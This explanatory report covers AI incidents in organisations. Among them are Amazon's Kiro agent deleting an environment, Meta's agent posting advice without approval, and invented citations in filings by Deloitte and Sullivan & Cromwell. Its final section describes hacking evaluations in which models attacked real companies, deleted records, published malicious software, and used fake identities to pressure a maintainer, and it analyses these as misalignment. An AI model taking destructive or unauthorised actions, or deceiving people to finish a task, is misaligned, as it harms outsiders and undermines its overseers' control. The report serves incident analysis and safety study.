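The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to one system in mid-December. The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said the interruption affected one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The interruption was minor compared with an AWS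 outage in October 2025, which took many companies' websites and apps offline for 15 hours.

The March 2026 outages affected Amazon's shopping site and were unrelated to AWS. On 2 March, customers saw the wrong delivery times in their carts. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a post quoting Business Insider, reports nearly 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors. On 5 March, the site and app failed for about six hours, and shoppers could not check out or see prices. Particle News, a service that summarises other outlets' reports, puts that day's loss at 6.3 million orders, but this figure needs better support.

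The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described an internal briefing note that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI. On 20 February and 11 March, Amazon published rebuttals of the newspaper's reporting (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). The table compares the newspaper's claims with Amazon's.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
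|---|---|---|
| Did Kiro cause the December interruption? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error; it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| What was wrong with the access controls? | Kiro had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Was there a second AWS incident? | Yes, involving an older tool, Amazon Q Developer | At first, that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service; later, that no second event affected AWS |
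| Was AI-written code involved in March? | The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors | No; one incident involved bad advice from an AI tool |
| Did AI-assisted changes need senior sign-off? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer made them | No |

The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon's published rebuttal does not address the claim that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a different figure for its length. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had more access than intended. Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions. Both descriptions are consistent with Kiro inheriting excessive access from the engineer. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory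 for production access, which supports the employees' claim that nobody else had needed to approve the change.

Amazon's statements about a second incident are harder to reconcile. It first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", but later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident caused damage only outside AWS, or if Amazon was counting only effects on customers. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without the internal review of that incident.

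### The dispute over AI-written code and senior sign-off

The main evidence that AI played a part in several of the retail outages is the briefing note for a meeting on 10 March, which listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards as a contributing factor. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the Financial Times's report that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding, or someone may have corrected a careless draft.

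Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims. According to Business Insider, an internal review listed Amazon's AI tool Q among the primary contributors to the 2 March incident. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, it was probably that one. The much longer outage on 5 March, which Amazon blamed on a faulty software deployment, would then not be an AI accident. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the week's outages as a reminder of the risks of deploying AI, but by Amazon's account only one of them illustrates those risks.

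Amazon goes too far in describing the cause of that one incident as "unrelated to AI". An AI tool gave wrong advice and an engineer acted on it. The outdated page and the engineer's failure to check it were causes too, and Amazon admitted that its systems let the error spread further than it should have. But the outage might well not have happened without the AI tool, so the tool was one of the causes. Amazon would have been more justified in saying that the AI had not written any faulty code.

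The dispute over senior sign-off may be a matter of wording. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind the shopping site, wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they did not need it. Soon afterwards, NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical retail systems, which required two reviews of each change. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that engineers had to document changes more fully and follow automated reliability checks.

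If the two-review rule covered all changes to those systems, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI, even though it was tightening its approvals after the outages. A rule for every change makes more sense than one for AI-assisted changes alone, because under the narrower rule engineers would have to decide how much AI help counts, and some would have an incentive not to mention it.

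### What a human with the same permissions would have done

Amazon argued that the December interruption could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. That was possible, because the misconfigured role would also have allowed a person to delete the environment. A narrower role would have stopped either a person or Kiro.

A person would probably have been less likely to delete the system, though people do delete live systems by mistake. An engineer who knew Cost Explorer would have expected a deletion to interrupt the service, and would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. Even a tired or inexperienced engineer might have hesitated or asked a colleague. The excessive permissions made the deletion possible, but it also happened because the agent chose that repair, which the explanation "user error" leaves out.

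The answer is clearer for PocketOS, because Railway had built different protections for people and programs. A human might easily have confused the staging and production volumes, as some commenters argued, but would probably have deleted the volume on Railway's website, where they would have had 48 hours to undo it. To do what the agent did, they would have had to search unrelated files for a token and write an API request, with time to reconsider at each step. The same mistake by a human would therefore have been less likely and less harmful.

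The March advice best supports Amazon's argument, because a colleague who had read the same outdated wiki could have given the same wrong answer. But the tool may still have made a difference. An engineer who opens an old wiki page can often see when it was last edited, and a summary may leave that out. It is not publicly known whether the tool's summary did.

Comparing outage rates for changes made with and without AI could test Amazon's claim of coincidence. If AI tools helped with 60% of all changes and had no effect on the risk, about 60% of outages would involve AI by chance. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It has not published the figures needed to check this, which are the number of changes made with and without AI and the number of outages that followed each. Roytburg describes four serious retail incidents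 in one week, and by Amazon's count AI was involved in one. That does not suggest an unusual risk, but four incidents are far too few to rule one out.

Amazon was both the provider and the deployer of Kiro, since it built the tool, set the access rules and employed the engineer. Attributing the incident to "user error" would clear the product that Amazon wants to sell of blame, but Amazon would still be responsible for the mistake, as a customer would be if its own engineer had made it.

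### The 80% target

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that it tracked adoption closely. In November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer interruption, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described an internal memo that encouraged engineers to use Kiro. In the memo, Amazon said it did not plan to support additional outside tools. It would use its engineers' feedback to improve its own, so engineers working on live systems were also helping to develop a product.

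A weekly target measures whether people use a tool, but not how well they use it. ATG's leaders made a similar mistake when they counted the miles their cars drove. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon also ranked staff on internal leaderboards by how much AI they used, and some employees gave unnecessary work to an in-house platform called MeshClaw to raise their totals. This practice is called "tokenmaxxing", after the units of text that models process (the PocketOS agent found a different kind of token). MeshClaw could start code deployments, so some staff were inflating their figures with a tool that could change live systems.

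Amazon said that usage would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed that managers were tracking it anyway. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune (2026) that people will use something more if they think it will help them succeed. He also defended having some incentive, because most people will not change how they work without one. This is a fair point, and a target for trying a new tool may do little harm if it excludes the most sensitive systems.

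The pressure to meet the target plausibly made it seem normal to let agents work unsupervised, but this evidence does not show that the target caused an outage. A developer could meet it by asking for help with a few lines of code once a week, without giving an agent access to production. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Staff cuts may also have contributed. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and several engineers said their teams were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages.

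By October 2026, Amazon's senior engineers had accepted much of the criticism of the metrics. Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to staff, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, which called measures such as token usage and AI adoption "deeply flawed". It warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated, and said it was better to judge engineers by long-term results. It also said the measures still correlate well with useful output. Even if they do, output is a poor guide to safety, because a team can deliver more code and cause more outages at the same time.

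### Harm through advice and spending

In March 2026 an agent at Meta caused a security incident without changing any system itself. According to press reports, an engineer asked it to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and it posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice, which exposed company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

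Narrower permissions would have helped Meta less than PocketOS. Meta could have stopped the agent from posting, but an employee used legitimate access to make the change that exposed the data. The accident was more like the one involving Amazon's wiki, where the company also relied on a person to check what the AI had written. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that a weak safeguard. A second reviewer would be more useful if they checked the change's effect on the system instead of rereading the same advice.

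An agent can also do harm when every step it takes is permitted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reports that an AI job at Amazon cost $1.8 million, overshot its budget by 860% and failed. Those figures imply a budget of just under $190,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, adds that nobody noticed the overspending for nearly five months. Checks on destructive commands would not have caught this, because the harm came from the total spending rather than any single action. A spending limit that stopped the job at twice its budget would have saved about $1.4 million.

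## Invented citations in court filings and consulting reports

Like Amazon and Meta, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte Australia and the leading New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell relied on employees to check what AI tools had written. Both firms had trained their staff in the risks of AI and had rules for reviewing its output, but Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent books, and Sullivan & Cromwell gave a federal judge a motion containing false citations.

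### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to check the system's code against the law and government policy. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte finished its report in July 2025.

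Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen references to works that did not exist, according to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of them. Two were books supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* and *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*. Crawford is a real legal scholar, and Federation Press, the publisher named in the footnotes, had published a book of hers with a similar title. A specialist might wonder why they had never heard of the two invented books, but most officials would have no reason to check.

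Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to Australia's finance department. DEWR had considered the risks and agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Just before finishing, Deloitte also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool for "publishing related tasks", including shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. Deloitte mentions no consent for this second use in the letter. The false references came from a job that probably looked too clerical to need a risk assessment, although a model can only complete a citation by supplying facts, such as a missing title or year.

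Deloitte gave two different accounts of its checks. In its September letter, it said that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with company policy and had caught some of the errors. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte needs a better way of reviewing if diligent reviewers missed the errors, or a way of detecting skipped reviews if staff didn't carry them out.

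DEWR published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of the country. Tadros and Karp (2025) noted in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the original had also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the contract's value. The figure emerged at a Senate hearing, and the Greens, an opposition party, publicised it in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). More corrections followed in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

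The government had paid to find out whether its system followed the law. An invented quotation from a judge makes the report's other legal claims harder to trust, although the false references do not show that Deloitte misread the code.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. The motion contained AI "hallucinations", falsehoods that a language model presents as fact. A rival firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to the judge in a letter (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026).

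Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University examined 114 US cases of this kind in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Sullivan & Cromwell, however, is a large firm, and Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us* (2026) noted that it advises OpenAI on deploying AI safely and ethically.

The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and verified that they had. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation independently. Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed these rules when preparing the motion, and that the ordinary citation review had then missed the errors. He did not name the AI tool or explain why either safeguard failed.

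A schedule attached to the letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections change only a page, volume or year in the citation of a real case. Others replace quotations. The motion quoted one court as finding that defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the correction substitutes a phrase about a party that "may move or conceal assets". Both versions support the same argument, which may be why nobody questioned the original.

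Dietderich said he did not believe AI had caused the smaller errors in the firm's other filings. One of those filings gave a real Amnesty International report the wrong subtitle, "Forced Online Scam Labour in Cambodia", which the firm had to correct. A person can misremember a subtitle, but language models also make this kind of mistake, so readers can't tell from the error alone whether AI caused it.

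A brief that Boies Schiller filed in July 2025 also allegedly cited a nonexistent case (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Rules about AI tools do not cover every way AI text reaches a lawyer. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court in England, apparently after an internet search produced an AI answer (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*).

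### Why a language model invents a source

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If a case appears in thousands of the documents the model learned from, the most likely citation is usually the correct one. For an obscure article, the model may have learned only who writes about the subject, which journals cover it and how titles are usually worded. It can still produce an author, title, journal and page number that fit together, so the citation looks real. Unless the developer adds a search tool, nothing in this process checks whether the cited article exists.

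Legal research tools search a database first and give the model what they find. This makes invented cases less common, but the model can still misdescribe real ones. In *Hallucination‐Free?*, Magesh (2025) tested such tools, though the ones tested are now old. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives their error rates as 17% to 33%.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested several models on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than earlier models. According to Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026), a Stanford study that included models from late 2026 found that the newest ones almost never invent references. The results are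 compatible because GPT-5.1 is about a year old and legal drafting requires unusually obscure sources.

### Why readers do not check

If 5 of a report's 100 references are false, a reader who checks five at random has a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong, and will then trust the other 95 more than before. Good prose also makes readers trust the references more. A badly written paragraph with a strange footnote looks careless, but a language model writes equally smoothly whether or not it has a source.

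Automation bias also affects people who know the risks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest. The trial was small and no patient was at risk, but it suggests that the sort of training Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell provided does not remove automation bias.

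*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. The 66% includes anyone who had ever done so, so it doesn't give the share of outputs that go unchecked. KPMG later published a report on AI that contained invented citations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations*).

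For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 office workers and other professionals. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This is only a correlation between self-reports, but it fits Deloitte's case, since most consultants would trust AI to format a footnote.

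### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Firms buy these tools to save time, and checking uses some of it up. Suppose AI saves a lawyer five hours on a brief with 40 citations. The saving disappears once checking takes more than

300 minutes ÷ 40 citations = 7.5 minutes per citation.

Checking that each case exists might take two minutes, or 80 minutes in total, which still saves the lawyer 3 hours and 40 minutes. Reading the relevant passage of each case to check that it supports the argument might take ten minutes, or 400 minutes in total, so the lawyer would have been faster writing the brief without AI.

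The comparison slightly overstates the extra checking that AI requires, because a careful lawyer also checks a brief written by hand. But a lawyer who found the cases by reading them has already done most of that checking, so part of the five hours saved came from not reading the cases. The Princeton researchers add that newer models cite more cases, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check. With 60 citations, the break-even point would fall to five minutes per citation.

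When someone skips the check, the work also usually falls to someone else. Rudge checked citations that Deloitte had not, and Boies Schiller checked those in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing. Judges have to check citations too, and sometimes fail. Atherton lists a case in which an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in its own decision.

Extra reviewers help less than a firm might expect, because each may assume that another has opened the sources. In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but did not fine the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). He took responsibility, but his signature had added little protection. A firm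 can more easily enforce an instruction to "verify everything" if it names one person to open every source and record having done so.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. His database had 116 cases that May, when Willison wrote about it, and 712 in December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

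The pace may now be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI. But the latest figures will probably rise, because he finds some decisions late. His total has grown by about 1,620 since late December, and only 1,390 of those cases are from 2026, so the other 230 or so are presumably older decisions. Courts can also take months to rule on a bad filing. The judge fined the Delaware lawyers the year after they filed their brief.

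Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, or that the parties corrected before a judge wrote about them. It covers the United States best, because American court records are easier to get.

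Most of the entries are not accidents in organisations. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, and the documented cases include only the errors that someone caught. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* finds one documented hallucination for every 41,000 US cases, but it counts all of the roughly 40 million cases since 2023, including those in which nobody used AI. The low figure is still somewhat reassuring, and Charlotin himself told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

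Scientific papers are easier to audit in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. Consulting reports, unlike court filings, usually have no opponent with a reason to look for mistakes, so public cases like Deloitte's may be a small share of the total.

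### What sanctions have achieved

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had at first defended the citations and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The case was widely publicised, but the number of similar cases involving lawyers rose for at least the next two years. The fine may still have had an effect, because far more lawyers were using AI by then.

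Most penalties since have been modest. Vaquill counted 587 cases involving lawyers, and courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. In the 158 cases with a monetary award, the median was $3,000, though the largest exceeded $110,000. If an unchecked brief has, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is $3, which is too little on its own to justify 400 minutes of checking. Lawyers have more to fear from an angry client or a suspension. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months.

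Courts have also been inconsistent. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions.

Sanctions have probably done more to change what lawyers do after someone finds an error. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been frank. Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to the judge two days after Dietderich learned of the problem, and listed every correction. Other lawyers have made only a show of correcting their work. One, whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft, asked Anthropic's Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Another, who according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't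 Need a Fake Case* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged.

### Better models and less careful readers

Charlotin regards hallucination as mostly a technical problem, and the fall in his quarterly figures supports this view. But people may check less as the tools improve, so more invented citations could reach the court even if the model produces fewer. For example, if a model invents 50 citations in every 1,000 and a suspicious lawyer misses 10% of them, 5 reach the court. If a better model invents only 10, but the lawyer now trusts it and misses 60%, 6 reach the court.

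Dell'Acqua (2022) tested the idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. This is one experiment on a different task, and it doesn't show that law firms would be safer with worse AI. If a model almost never errs, few mistakes will get through even if nobody checks its output. The danger is greatest when a model is accurate enough for people to trust it but still makes regular errors.

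The remaining errors may also be harder to find. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A real case that does not support the argument will pass a database search and perhaps a quick skim (Advocate Magazine, *How AI introduces errors into your documents*). Software can do the two-minute check that a case exists, but someone still has to spend ten minutes reading the case to check that it supports the argument. A lawyer who has just seen software confirm that 40 cases exist may feel little need to read them.

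## AI tests that reached real organisations in July 2026

In late July and early August 2026, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had acted against real organisations or people during tests rather than in public use. These cases count as organisational accidents or near misses because organisations designed and ran the tests, and the models' actions reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

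The tests measured how well a model can hack. Developers and governments want to know this before a model becomes widely available, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another computer on a simulated network. This is safe only if the model can't reach systems outside the simulation, or leaves those systems alone.

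### Anthropic, Meta and the same contractor

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left a sealed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then began checking its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three cases where Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments from a contractor, Irregular.

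These environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic thought they were not and its prompts told the models so. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said neither company had known about the fault, but it did not explain who had misunderstood what. The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden data.

The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
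- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Meta reported a similar case. One of its models was supposed to attack a fictitious company but instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Meta said Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access. Irregular said it had fixed the problems and was developing new standards for such tests.

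A faulty set-up at one supplier exposed outsiders to the models of two competing developers. Hiring a specialist adds no safeguard if the developer assumes the specialist has sealed the network and the specialist assumes something else. Someone could probably have found the fault in a minute by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment. Checking whether a real company had the fictional target's name would have been almost as easy.

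Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Tests run by outside companies were the largest gap.

### Months without anyone noticing

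The earliest of the three cases dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The company started its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the three cases on 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it initially reached had not detected the intrusions, but the public software registry's automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour.

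Anthropic began its review, which it called proactive, only after a competitor had disclosed a failure. It found the cases before any victim complained, but its first search was incomplete. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found more runs with internet access. One contained a fourth intrusion that had gone unnoticed since January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, extending far beyond its hacking tests, and found no other case of similar severity. It had notified everyone affected by the time it published these results in September.

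### The UK institute's deliberate choice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking exercise. It wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and the models needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

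In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. This attempt was a near miss under the OECD's definitions, while the AI Incident Database lists the events as *Incident 1633*.

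AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test itself. Before publishing its findings on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties. It has since scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

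| | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by choice |
| What the organisers expected | A sealed simulation | Models would use the internet for tools and leave outsiders alone |
| Instructions about the internet | The prompt wrongly told the model it had none | No instruction to avoid it |
| Runs that affected or targeted outsiders | 7, in four incidents | 10 of 122 |
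| Time before discovery | About three months for the April case, seven for the January case | Three days |
| What led to the discovery | OpenAI's disclosure, then preparations for METR's review | An alert to the security team |

AISI set up its network as planned, but the plan relied on an earlier judgment that open access was acceptable for weaker models. The institute admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also made an ordinary configuration mistake. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules, which may have encouraged models to look outside them. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some models went beyond the rules even when they had the information needed to solve the exercise properly.

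The behaviour at AISI began on 25 July, two days after Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests and five days before Anthropic published its findings. AISI might have paused if Anthropic had immediately warned everyone testing Mythos 5. But Anthropic had confirmed its cases only the day before the behaviour began, which left very little time for a warning.

### The case for an accident of configuration

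On 30 July, Anthropic initially said that its cases were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings.

Several facts support this. The models had instructions to attack something, false information about the internet and no list of permitted targets. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a system that looked real could still have been part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available products, which the company believes would have blocked the behaviour.

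Opus 4.7 fits this reading fairly well. In its written reasoning, the model identified the target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the model could reach it. When Anthropic later reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A prompt with a clear list of targets might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the first three cases.

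Outside experts also blamed the people running the tests. In the Axios article *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, said the cases reflected "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI companies were moving too fast to do things well. Her explanation applies less obviously to AISI, which has no product to sell, though it had also failed to keep up with the models.

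### The case for misalignment

A human contractor who discovered that a supposedly simulated target was a real business would be expected to stop, but Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then gave reasons for treating the internet as simulated and continued.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its initial assessment. It said it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now identified two forms of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

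The strongest evidence came from reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the recorded test and changed the information it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did little to change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the test to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from real systems. The model could therefore identify real systems from the evidence, but it interpreted that evidence differently in the middle of the task.

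The reruns also weakened one of the more reassuring findings from July. Anthropic had pointed out that the internal research model, its newest, stopped the attack on its own. When researchers restarted that model from points in the same run, it usually continued, so the original outcome may have been luck.

AISI found a similar pattern. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. Open internet access alone can't explain this difference, but ability might explain part of it. A weaker model may be just as likely to try to reach outsiders but fail to find a way.

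### AISI's October follow-up

AISI and Anthropic both published assessments of the British case on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

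*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results. The researchers recreated the test with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

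Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. After they added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, while facts about the victim had almost none. This is worrying because the model should respect outsiders without being ordered to. It also partly supports the view that the harm was accidental, since one clear sentence might have prevented most of it. But the prohibition still failed 3 times in 25 (12%), which is far too often for a safeguard that has to work by itself.

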